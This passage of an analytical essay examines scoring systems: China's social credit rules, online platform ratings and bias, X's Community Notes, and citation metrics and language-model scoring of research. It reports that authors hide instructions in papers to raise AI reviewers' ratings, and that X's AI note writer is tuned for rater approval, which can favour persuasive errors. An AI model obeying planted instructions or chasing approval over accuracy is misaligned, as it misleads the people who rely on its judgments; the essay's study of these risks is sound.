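A national law was supposed to define social credit, but the draft that the commission published for comment in late 2022 did not define its main concepts. The draft then disappeared from public view for two years. A June 2024 plan included moving ahead with it. NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, a page that tracks the bill, still listed it as not enacted in January 2026. 人民日报's *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (2026), a report from the Communist Party's newspaper, did not include it among the bills for the legislature's August session.

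Without a law, the central government has relied on lists and administrative rules. An editorial from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, *以更有效的激励机制促进诚实守信* (2026), describes three from 2026. A list of permitted penalties, issued in March, is meant to stop local governments from inventing their own. Rules on "credit repair", by which people clear their records, took effect in April. A list of rewards, issued in November, covers 25 categories of people and organisations that government departments recognise as trustworthy. 魏 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *事关守信激励措施 两部门作出部署*, that the list contains more than 200 rewards. Government departments can offer honours, faster paperwork and fewer inspections, while companies can offer easier air travel, financial services and membership benefits on internet platforms.

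Provinces and cities have meanwhile passed their own rules. Fujian's regulation, in force since 16 September 2026, requires courts to keep penalties for defaulters in proportion to the offence and sets up procedures for objections, credit repair and complaints. Since the start of 2025, the province's courts have handled credit repair about 71,000 times for individuals and for more than 9,500 companies.

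Chongqing, a municipality in southwest China, announced a broader measure in November 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers companies, sole traders, individuals, social organisations, public institutions and the government. Individuals get points, and all the others get a grade from A to D. According to *《重庆市公共信用评价管理办法》出台* (2026), a report in the city's daily newspaper, 重庆日报, officials may use the points only to decide on rewards, never as grounds for a penalty. The authorities must publish the indicators, the method and how often they update the results. The department that made an evaluation must answer an objection within five working days. Anyone who disagrees with the answer can ask the development and reform authorities for a review, and they must respond within three working days.

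These protections would have helped a resident of Meritown in 2019. The deadlines are short enough to matter to someone waiting for a permit. But the deadlines guarantee only quick answers, and both come from the government that runs the scheme.

The line between rewards and penalties is also less clear than the rule suggests. In the Fujian city of Xiamen, residents with enough "egret points" can see a doctor at 67 public hospitals without paying a deposit or queuing several times to settle the bill. About 999,000 people have signed up, and the city says they have saved more than 14 million minutes, or about 14 minutes each. Nobody loses much by going without this perk, but if a city gave 90 percent of its residents a large discount on heating, the other 10 percent would effectively be paying a surcharge. A reward-only rule therefore protects people only if the rewards are small, or at least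 not things that people need.

### How little of this is AI

These schemes relied on points tables, and in some places volunteers did the scoring. MERICS calls social credit the least digitised of China's technology-driven surveillance projects and says it relied on human investigations, reports and decisions. Only 10 to 25 percent of the records in various sectoral blacklists reached the central databases. *Global AI Ethics* found that none of the data the system evaluated came from AI or facial recognition. *Trust is good, control is better*, a dissertation on the system's history, describes how the Communist Party put great faith in technology and then ran into competing bureaucracies.

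A newer risk index for companies comes closest to predictive scoring. It estimates how likely a company is to break the law and how much harm that would do, and regulators use it to decide how often to inspect the company. Some local trials have counted social media comments, which a competitor can fake. Others have treated a young legal representative as a sign of risk, which penalises people for their age.

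A language-model judge could take account of circumstances that Meritown's table ignores, such as whether a bankruptcy came from bad luck or fraud. But AI would also remove much of the limit on the old schemes, which could score only what committee staff saw and bothered to write down. *From Datafication to Data State* (2021) argues that if China fully joined up its credit systems and connected them to its other data projects, people's records would come to dominate their actual lives. That was a distant prospect when most records never reached the central databases. A model that could read messy files from many departments would bring it closer, although officials would still have a reason to give it flattering data.

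Policy changes would also be harder to see. When Meritown decided to punish people for not wearing masks, it had to write a rule with a point penalty, which residents could read and resent. With a language model, an official could shift everyone's score by changing a sentence in the instructions, without setting new point values for any behavior.

Appeals would also work less well. An official with five working days can check whether a drunk-driving conviction belongs to the right person. If a model has rated someone a mediocre neighbour based on a thousand pages about them, the official would have to read those pages and form their own opinion. Chongqing's duty to publish the method would help only if someone could state how the model weighs one act against another.

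## What do ratings on online platforms measure?

Chinese cities relied on officials and neighbourhood staff to report how residents behaved. Online platforms ask customers instead, and they started with the narrower purpose of giving buyers a reason to trust sellers. A buyer on eBay, for example, pays a stranger before the item ships. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) describe platform ratings as an attempt to imitate word of mouth among people who don't know each other.

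### How a platform calculates a reputation

For many years, eBay's main measure of a trader was the number of people who had left them positive feedback minus the number who had left negative feedback. A seller with 1,000 positives and 50 negatives scored 950, and a newcomer with 100 positives and no negatives scored 100. The newcomer would have ranked higher by share of positive feedback, with 100 percent against 95. eBay also gave feedback on someone's buying the same weight as feedback on their selling, although a person can pay promptly and still send out broken goods.

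A large online labour market, which Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied without naming it, uses a weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j d_j s_j}{\sum_j d_j}$$

Here $s_j$ is the employer's rating of project $j$, from one to five stars, and $d_j$ is the amount paid for it. A freelancer who gets five stars on one $1,000 project and one star on each of ten $10 projects has a reputation of 4.64. Each project's rating combines six marks. Skills and quality of work count for 40 percent, and availability, punctuality, communication and cooperation count for the other 60 percent.

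### Retaliation on eBay

eBay used to publish feedback as soon as either side submitted it, so a seller could answer a bad review with another. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, looked for signs of this in about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. Buyers and sellers each left feedback about 70 percent of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have done so in 49 percent of transactions, but the actual figure was 64 percent. When the seller went second, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.88, compared with 0.35 when the buyer did. Sellers who left negative feedback typically did so within a day if the buyer had just criticised them, and after about three days if the buyer had praised them.

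Buyers who expect retaliation have a reason not to report a bad transaction. Two thirds of the eBay users in one data set had a perfect record, yet Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21 percent of transactions.

One remedy is to hide both ratings until each side has submitted one or the deadline has passed. RentACoder, a marketplace for programmers, did this in 2005, and the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, while the average rating hardly changed. In 2007 eBay instead let buyers add detailed ratings that sellers could not answer. Both remedies may lead people to report fewer good trades, because the hope of getting praise in return encourages them to leave ratings. On Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers leave ratings, they do so for about 41 percent of purchases.

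### Why ratings rise

The labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied already hid ratings in this way, but its average score still rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of projects with a perfect rating rose from 33 to 85 percent. Scores also rose in four other marketplaces.

To check whether the freelancers had simply got better, the economists looked at what employers told the platform privately when asked if they would hire the same person again. Over about nine months, these private answers got worse while the same employers' public ratings of the same jobs went up slightly. About 15 percent of employers said privately that they would probably or definitely not rehire the freelancer, but fewer than 4 percent gave three stars or less in public.

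The written comments also suggest that employers' standards fell. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. The economists trained a model on early reviews to predict the stars from the text, then applied it to later reviews. They estimate that lower standards account for more than half of the rise in ratings over six years. An earlier draft, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, put the share at 35 to 45 percent or more, so the figure is uncertain.

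The platform then began showing the private scores to future employers, as averages over several jobs, so freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. Fear of retaliation should not have affected these scores much, but they started rising at once, while the written comments changed little. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers didn't want to damage anyone's prospects. High ratings also lead to more high ratings, because once most people have five stars, a four-star rating hurts a freelancer's prospects, and an employer who would once have given four gives five instead.

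Here the raters distorted the score because they knew it mattered, whereas in most examples of Goodhart's law the people being scored distort the measure. If a town asked neighbours to rate each other, they would probably distort the scores for the same reason, and the distortion would get worse as the rewards grew.

### Fake reviews

Businesses can also post fake reviews. A 2016 study by Luca and Zervas, summarised by Filippas and colleagues, examined restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had flagged as suspicious. These reviews became more common over time, and restaurants used them both to praise themselves and to hurt competitors. The software can make mistakes, so some flagged reviews may be genuine. Mayzlin and colleagues avoided identifying individual fakes by comparing the same hotels' reviews on Expedia, where only customers could post, and TripAdvisor, where anyone could.

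Filippas and colleagues write that this kind of fraud isn't possible in the labour market they study, because only an employer who has completed a contract can leave a rating, and ratings from larger contracts count for more. That seems too strong, since a freelancer could pay a friend to hire them. But the fraud would still require moving money through the platform, and this requirement matters more now that a language model can write a convincing review for almost nothing.

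### From five stars to thumbs

Customers' ratings can also be sincere but unfair. In 2025, Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles published a study in *Nature* of a home repair platform in the United States and Canada. The platform had replaced its five-star scale with a thumbs up or thumbs down without warning users. Franklin's *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system* reports that the data covered 100,759 jobs and 69,971 ratings. *When star ratings turn sour*, published by Rotman Insights Hub at the university where two of the researchers work, adds that the new form asked only whether customers would use the worker again.

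| | White workers | Non-white workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, five-star scale | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Share of ratings with five stars | 86.9% | 83.4% |
| Earnings under the five-star scale | $1.00 | $0.91 |
| Share of ratings with thumbs up | 95.9% | 95.4% |

Workers who joined after the change showed no racial gap in earnings for the same job. Workers who joined earlier may still have had their old ratings.

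Some of the improvement may come from moving the cut-off rather than from fairer judgments. Suppose that customers' impressions follow a bell curve and that bias lowers their impression of every non-white worker by the same amount. The five-star figures then imply a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations:

$$\Phi^{-1}(0.869) - \Phi^{-1}(0.834) \approx 0.15$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. A job has to be worse to get a thumbs down than to lose one star, and fewer impressions lie near that lower cut-off. If white workers get a thumbs up 95.9 percent of the time, the same bias would give non-white workers

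$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.959) - 0.15\big) \approx 94.4\%$$

The gap would shrink from 3.5 points to 1.5 even if every customer stayed as biased as before. The actual gap was 0.5 points, so the new question may also have made customers judge more fairly, though a difference this small could be chance.

Follow-up experiments described in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* suggest that the question raters are asked matters. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality gave non-white workers lower ratings on a five-star scale. This bias had less effect when participants rated with thumbs up or down, and also when they used five stars but were told to consider only whether the work was good or bad. A platform might therefore reduce the effect of this bias somewhat by changing its instructions while keeping the stars.

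Thumbs-up-or-down ratings make it harder to identify the best workers. If one plumber satisfies 97 percent of customers and another satisfies 93 percent, each needs about 235 ratings before the gap is twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out luck. The researchers reply that star ratings barely separated good workers from excellent ones either, since 85 percent were already perfect. That is fair, but thumbs also hide remaining bias. Some customers may still think slightly less of non-white plumbers, and the platform no longer collects the data that would reveal it.

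The platform also paid workers with lower average ratings a smaller share of the revenue from each job, so a small bias of 0.07 stars led to a 9 percent difference in income. It could have ended this practice and kept the star ratings. The study covered only men, so it is unclear how far the result extends. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* reports that customers of a large US restaurant chain rated female servers lower than male ones, even though most of the staff were women.

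### Credit for agreement between opponents

If a platform averages its ratings, a large group of like-minded raters can decide the result. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), is designed to prevent this. Volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

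The original model, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published under the system's earlier name, predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

where $\mu$ is the overall tendency to rate notes helpful, $i_u$ is how generous this rater is, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is apart from anyone's viewpoint. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints, so their product is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. Nobody labels the raters. The model finds the values that best fit past ratings, and in practice the line roughly matches left and right in politics.

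Suppose that three quarters of raters are on the right ($f_u = 1$) and the rest are on the left ($f_u = -1$), that $\mu$ is 0.5, and that all raters are equally generous ($i_u = 0$). Two notes get these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Raters on the right | Raters on the left | Average | Viewpoint $f_n$ | Note term $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
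| Bridging note | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |

The two notes have the same average rating, but in the model, the raters' politics account for much of the partisan note's success. X uses the note term as the score, so the bridging note gets the higher score. X's formula separates out personal opinions that follow from a rater's political side, which the NeurIPS organisers' formula for reviewers' scores does not do.

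The published notes seem to be useful. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X's parent company, cite outside studies of it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. One found that 97 percent of the notes checked on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, and another found that reposts fell by 46 percent once a post had a note.

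But when Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings in *Two Fault Lines*, they found that X had published only 10.85 percent of notes. They also found that one line of viewpoints isn't enough. People disagree along a second, largely separate line, which Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5 percent of those that were also neutral on this second line, and 11.7 percent of those furthest from neutral. X may be right not to publish these last notes, since one side doesn't find them helpful. But its model records them as less helpful, when they actually divide people in a way it can't represent.

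A small minority of raters cast most of the ratings, and notes in small languages often get too few ratings to qualify. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a simulation in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appear.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, but only people rate them. One system, which X's parent company runs using versions of its Grok language model, wrote 41 percent of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52 percent of those that X showed publicly.

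In an independent test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X published 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones. This comparison is unfair to the AI because it could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually appeared later and collected fewer ratings. In individual ratings, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher on the 0-to-1 scale among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. The AI notes also had slightly higher helpfulness scores among people who had rated every note on a post.

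Raters can find a note helpful even if it is false, and X's AI writer is optimized directly for their approval. Its developers trained it on what raters had liked, and it discards drafts that it predicts will fail. It also checks new ratings every minute, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, and can delete an unpopular note after as few as three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it also favors whatever persuades them, including errors that both sides believe. The accuracy study that Miller and colleagues cite appeared in 2024, before AI writers joined, so it can't show whether notes have remained accurate.

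### Choosing a seller or judging a person

Inflated ratings can still help a buyer choose a seller, because the buyer only needs to know who is likely to deliver and will soon find out if the rating was wrong. Average ratings are less useful when buyers want different things, a limit that *Beyond the Stars* (2025) examines. A parent can't tell from a restaurant's 4.5 stars whether it is a good place to bring a toddler.

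In 1996 eBay's first feedback system let any member give an opinion of any other member. By 2000 eBay accepted feedback only about actual trades. A buyer has direct evidence about a trade but knows very little about the seller's life. A plumber's average rating comes from people who could pay for a plumber, and reflects what they noticed, how kind they felt and possibly the plumber's race. It leaves out the apprentice he trained and the elderly neighbour whose boiler he fixes for free.

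A town could try to rate residents the way X rates notes, giving credit only for contributions that opposing groups both value. This would stop a majority from rewarding only its own side, but it would also give little credit to someone who exposed corruption in a party whose supporters resented the exposure. X can leave a note without a "helpful" or "not helpful" verdict, as it does for about 80 percent of human-written notes with enough ratings to judge. A scheme that scores every resident can't do this, because it has to give each of them a number.

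## Do citation counts and language models measure the merit of research?

Citations gave scientists a reputation system long before eBay had one. Researchers cite the earlier papers they build on, and universities count those citations when they hire and promote people. But researchers also cite papers to correct them, to credit a method, or out of habit, so a citation isn't quite a rating. The count is still tempting because it is easy to get and comes from people who know the subject. Language models now offer a second easy measure, a quality score based on a paper's text or only its abstract.

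### The h-index and the impact factor

The h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005, puts a whole career into one number. It is the largest number $h$ for which a researcher has $h$ papers with at least $h$ citations each. Here are three invented researchers:

| Researcher | Citations to each paper | Total citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 50, 18, 7, 5, 4, 1 | 85 | 4 |
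| Finn | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 36 | 6 |
| Gus | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |

Eva has four papers with at least four citations but not five with at least five, so her index is 4. Finn ranks first despite having the fewest citations, and Gus, whose only paper may have founded a field, ranks last. The index rewards a steady output of moderately useful papers. That is one reasonable idea of merit in research, but a committee that ranks people by h-index adopts it without discussing it.

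The journal impact factor describes journals instead of people. For 2025 it is

$$\text{JIF}_{2025} = \frac{\text{citations in 2025 to work the journal published in 2023 and 2024}}{\text{number of articles it published in 2023 and 2024}}$$

Committees often use a journal's impact factor, roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive, to judge papers that are too new to have citations of their own. But if a journal publishes 100 articles, of which one gets 500 citations and the others get one each, its impact factor is almost 6. Someone who wrote one of the other 99 then gets credit for citations to another person's article.

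### What happened when careers depended on citations

In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (2021), Vladlen Koltun and David Hafner tested whether the h-index still reflects scientists' opinions of each other by comparing it with scientific awards in biology, computer science, economics and physics. The correlation had fallen substantially over the years. Awards are an imperfect benchmark, because prize committees have fashions and favourites too. But the correlation fell less for a version of the index that divides each paper's citations among its authors, so a change in who wins awards probably can't explain the whole decline.

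Koltun and Hafner link the decline to larger teams. If a physics paper has 3,000 authors and 300 citations, the ordinary h-index credits every author with all 300, while their version credits each with a tenth of a citation. Some of this growth is necessary, since a particle accelerator needs thousands of people. Dividing citations equally is also crude, because it gives the person who had the idea the same credit as the person who checked the cables, but it is apparently still better than giving everyone full credit.

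Gaming is easier to see in Italy. A university reform there made promotion depend partly on citation metrics, through a national qualification that began soon after 2010. Alberto Baccini, Giuseppe De Nicolao and Eugenio Petrovich studied what followed in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (2019). They measured the share of a country's citations that come from within that country:

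$$\text{inwardness} = \frac{\text{citations from the country's own researchers}}{\text{all citations to the country's research}}$$

Baccini and colleagues compared Italy with the other G10 countries, a group of large industrial economies, from 2000 to 2016. After Italy's 2010 university reform, the share of its citations that came from within the country rose in a way not seen in the others. They think the most likely explanation is that Italian researchers cited themselves more and formed clubs to cite each other. National figures can't show motives, but the timing and the contrast with other countries make a harmless explanation less plausible.

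Researchers can also buy citations. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi surveyed professors at highly ranked universities and found that many evaluate people using Google Scholar, a free search engine that displays researchers' citation counts. The team then posed as a scientist they had invented and paid a service $300 for 50 citations, or $6 each.

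Clarivate, a company that sells citation data, publishes an annual list of highly cited researchers, and a well-known university ranking gives universities credit for employing them. The company removes candidates whose records suggest misconduct, such as extreme self-citation. It excluded about 550 people in 2022, more than 1,000 in 2023 and more than 2,000 in 2024. The 2024 list named 6,636 people, so almost a quarter of those whose citation counts qualified them failed the company's checks. Stricter checking may explain some of the increase. Either way, citation counts no longer work at the very top unless someone also judges whether the citations are honest.

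### The case for and against dropping metrics

Two reform efforts want universities to rely less on such numbers. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which a group of editors and publishers drafted in 2012, asks institutions not to use journal impact factors to judge individual papers or people. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), founded in 2022, commits its members to basing assessment mainly on expert judgment, supported by numbers. Neither effort favours replacing citation counts with another automatic score. The Research on Research Institute's *Machine learning, metrics & merit*, a notice for a workshop held with UK funders, warns that automated assessment may conflict with both DORA and CoARA.

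A reasonable defence of metrics is that they limit favouritism. Italy adopted its thresholds after years of complaints that professors gave posts to relatives and protégés. A rejected candidate can't easily prove that a committee underrated her ideas, but she can show that the winner has 10 citations and she has 400. Expert judgment is also a weak alternative, because two committees reading the same papers often disagree.

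This defence supports using metrics to check a committee's decisions, not to rank researchers. A university could require written reasons whenever a committee passes over someone with a much stronger record. A few extra citations would matter less, because nobody would lose a job over the difference between 390 and 400. A researcher who bought citations would still gain something, so someone would also have to check where the citations came from.

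### Asking a language model for a quality score

Most tests of language models as judges of research use material from the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national exercise in which panels of academics grade universities' work. According to REF 2029 (2026), the team running the next round, the results guide about £2 billion of public funding a year. *Designing large language model prompts to extract scores from messy text* (2026) describes the grading scale, on which four stars mean "world-leading" in originality, significance and rigour, three mean internationally excellent, two mean internationally recognised and one means nationally recognised.

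In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) gave models the REF's official instructions to its assessors, followed by a paper. The models had to write a short report and score the paper for rigour, originality, significance and overall quality, with fractions allowed. Because a model may give a different score each time, Thelwall asked five times and averaged the overall scores. Other studies repeat the request 30 times.

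A model's average score means little by itself, because models tend to give higher scores than people do and to bunch them together. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) give the example of a score of 3.05, which is almost useless until someone knows whether it falls in the top tenth of a set of papers or the bottom half. Researchers therefore compare the model's ranking of papers with the experts' ranking. A department with 500 papers can rank them this way, but a hiring committee with one applicant's three papers would also have to score many others for comparison.

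The expert scores in most large studies are also approximate. The REF destroys its scores for individual papers, so these studies give every paper the average score of the department that submitted it, and a weak paper from a strong department counts as a strong one. This error probably makes models look worse than they are at judging single papers, but it may also give them credit for recognising the kind of paper that strong departments write.

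### How closely the scores match experts' views

Thelwall and Yaghi (2025) compared ChatGPT's scores with these departmental averages in all 34 REF subject areas, in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* The correlation was slightly negative in clinical medicine (−0.12), and in the other 33 areas it ranged from 0.08 in philosophy to 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience. Another 2025 study by Thelwall used individual human scores for 51 papers instead of departmental averages and found a correlation of 0.67 after 30 runs, but all the human scores came from one person.

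Langfeldt and colleagues used a better source of expert opinion, the private ratings that the University of Sheffield's Information School gives to papers its staff put forward for the REF. Two colleagues review each paper, and senior staff then agree on a rating. With the authors' permission, the researchers obtained 58 of these papers with their ratings and ran each one 30 times through two versions of ChatGPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models' scores correlated moderately with the ratings, whether the models saw the full paper or only its title and abstract.

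Langfeldt and colleagues conclude from this last result that the scores are guesses rather than evaluations, since an expert would be expected to learn something from the full paper that the abstract left out. The written reports support this. The experts' comments were more specific and drew on knowledge of the field, while ChatGPT's were general and repetitive, and suggested improvements to papers already in print. The models date from 2024 and are well behind today's best, so newer ones may make better use of the full text. The sample is also small, comes from one department, and contains only work that its authors thought was among their best.

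A moderate correlation can sound more useful than it is. If a model's scores and the experts' scores both follow a bell curve and have correlation $r$, the chance that they put two randomly chosen papers in the same order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The table shows this chance and the risk that the experts consider a paper below average when the model places it exactly at the cutoff for the top tenth.

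| Correlation | Model and experts agree on the order of two papers | Paper at the model's top-tenth mark is below the experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 53% | 46% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 34% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 23% |
| 0.67 | 73% | 12% |
| 0.78 | 78% | 6% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the model ranks one pair in three in the wrong order, compared with one in two for random guessing. That might help a funder looking for broad patterns in 10,000 papers, but someone who lost a job because of one comparison would have good reason to complain.

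People usually have more than one paper, and averaging over ten of them might seem to solve the problem. Suppose the correlation for single papers is 0.5, which means that the model's errors vary three times as much as quality does. Suppose also that half of the variation in quality is between researchers and the rest is between papers by the same researcher. If the model's errors on different papers are unrelated, the correlation for ten-paper averages is

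$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55}{0.55 + 0.30}} \approx 0.80$$

where 0.55 is how much the averages vary in quality and 0.30 is how much they vary because of errors. But now suppose that half of the error is the same for all of a researcher's papers, perhaps because the model undervalues their topic or style. Averaging can't remove that half, so the 0.30 becomes 1.65 and the correlation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55}{0.55 + 1.65}} = 0.50$$

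which is no better than for a single paper. Running the model 30 times on each paper doesn't help with this kind of error either.

Results for whole universities can therefore look much better than results for people. In 2022, researchers tested an older kind of AI system on papers from the REF. It gave the same score as human reviewers at most 72 percent of the time, yet its averages for institutions correlated very highly with the human ones. The researchers still said it was not accurate enough to help the panels.

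### Which papers get higher scores than they should

Whether averaging works for individuals depends on what causes the errors, and one cause is the author's employer. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) took ten articles from a leading journal and replaced the real authors with invented ones. They combined 40 names with four universities: Harvard, Stanford, and a less famous public university in the same state as each. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then acted as editor and reviewer. It answered five requests about each manuscript, 50 times for every combination of name and university, and produced 402,500 responses in all.

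The same manuscripts got lower quality scores in every field when they were attributed to the less famous universities. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller, and most of it could have been chance after correction for the number of comparisons. One exception was that women did worse relative to men at the less famous universities than at Harvard and Stanford. Naming any author at all made the model 1.7 percentage points less likely to recommend rejection, which is about a quarter of the average rejection rate.

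These estimates are precise because they draw on hundreds of thousands of responses, but they concern only ten papers, all good enough for a top journal. Prestige might matter more for a mediocre paper, where the text gives a reviewer less reason to be sure. Human reviewers also have this bias. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at an economics journal in which hiding authors' names lowered the acceptance rate for people from top institutions.

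Hiding the names may not always prevent a model from identifying who wrote a paper. GPT-4o-mini named the people who had written six of the ten papers before the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts. Langfeldt and colleagues had thought such recognition unlikely, because models seem to hold little information about individual articles. They could still be right about most papers, since several of these ten had circulated as drafts or attracted press coverage, and most papers do neither. If so, the people a model can still recognise are those who are already well known.

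The effect of a paper's topic is harder to test than the effect of prestige, because nobody can change the topic and leave everything else the same. Thelwall scored 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals with two models that anyone can download, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. With the OpenAI model, the word "virus" appeared in 8.7 percent of the higher-scoring half of articles and 3.2 percent of the lower-scoring half, while "questionnaire" appeared in 1.8 percent of the higher half and 5.3 percent of the lower. This doesn't prove bias, because virus research might be better than questionnaire research. But the two models' scores also differed systematically. Gemma gave relatively higher scores to machine learning research, and since the models can't both be right, at least one of them is biased.

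In the same study, the average scores for the 15 journals correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 across the two models and the two kinds of input. This agreement does not prove the scores were accurate, because no human expert had scored any of the articles. Thelwall also mentions an analysis of more than 122,000 REF papers in which human panels tended to give lower scores to education and qualitative research, but leaves open whether that was bias.

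The first author's gender seems to matter a little even when the model isn't given it. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026) used ChatGPT's scores for 89,744 REF papers, based on titles and abstracts without author details. It ranked the papers within each subject by ChatGPT's score and by the departmental average of the experts' scores. Papers with a male first author did slightly better under ChatGPT's ranking than under the experts'. Since the model had no names, the cause must be something that differs on average between men's and women's papers, such as topic or writing style. The experts may also have been biased, so the gap doesn't show whether ChatGPT's scores or theirs were wrong.

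Scores follow a similar pattern by country. According to Thelwall, an earlier study found that papers by authors from large Western countries tended to get higher scores, though the effect varied by field. That study had no human scores for comparison. Researchers in richer countries may have written better papers because they had better equipment, or the models may give higher scores to the kind of English and the kinds of problem common there.

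Authors have the most control over how they describe their work. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, searched the abstracts of about 99,000 REF papers for 282 phrases that claim novelty, such as "the first evidence". About one abstract in six contained at least one, and ChatGPT scored these papers 0.08 to 0.11 points higher overall, depending on the broad field. In medicine and the life sciences, the advantage was largest for originality, the quality these phrases claim, at 0.116 points, compared with only 0.002 for rigour.

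A tenth of a point can matter because the scores are so close together. With the OpenAI model in Thelwall's study, only 0.48 points separated the highest and lowest of the 15 journal averages. Kousha and Thelwall stress that the phrases may not have caused the difference, because papers that claim to be first sometimes are. Being first would be a fair reason for a higher score.

Kousha and Thelwall review smaller experiments which suggest that wording has some effect of its own on models' scores. In one, researchers rewrote 120 conference submissions to make the claims of novelty sound more confident or more cautious, and asked five models to score them. Confident versions generally scored higher than the originals and cautious ones lower, though the size of the effect varied between models. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) compared how strongly features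 such as length and linguistic complexity were linked to ChatGPT's scores and to experts' scores. According to Kousha and Thelwall's summary, complexity was more strongly linked to ChatGPT's scores than to experts' scores in many fields.

Models may still miss novelty that experts see. Kousha and Thelwall describe a study of 139 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. Proposals that human reviewers rated as more novel were more likely to be funded, but they were no more likely to win when ChatGPT-4o compared proposals in pairs. Together with the results on wording, this suggests that a researcher who writes cautiously about an original idea could score lower for the wording and get no credit for the novelty.

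Language models can also miss serious flaws. In 2025 Thelwall and four colleagues asked ChatGPT 30 times to evaluate each of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retraction or the relevant problem, and many of the papers got high scores. An abstract based on invented data looks much like any other. Checking each paper against a list of retractions would prevent some of these failures, but only after someone else had found the error or fraud.

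Language models can also overrate weak papers. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini rate 1,441 conference papers and compared its ratings with those of human reviewers. They told the model to be critical and showed it a sample paper for each possible rating, but it still rated the weaker papers too generously. Its ratings of stronger papers were closer to the reviewers' ratings. Instructions that authors hide in a paper for an AI reviewer raised ratings only slightly in some versions of the test but substantially in others.

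Averaging does not remove most of these errors. A researcher who studies nursing with questionnaires, works at a little-known university and writes modest abstracts will probably do the same for the next paper. The model would then err in the same direction on ten of this person's papers, and the average score would look reliable but be wrong.

### AI reviews at large conferences

Conferences have a more urgent reason than universities to use AI, because they are running out of reviewers. AAAI, a large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and needed more than 28,000 people to handle them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Generating the AI reviews took less than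 a day and cost less than a dollar per paper.

The system examined each paper in five stages, covering story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then criticised and revised its own draft. The organisers did not let it give a score or recommend a decision, and it did not replace any human reviewer.

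In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria. On a five-point scale of agreement, the AI reviews led by 0.67 points for finding technical errors. On the other three criteria, respondents thought the AI reviews put more emphasis on minor issues, contained more technical errors and gave slightly more bad advice. About 54 percent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20 percent did not.

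Answering was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, but they also had little to fear from them because the reviews had no scores attached. A bad human review can get a paper rejected, which could affect the author's opinion of the review.

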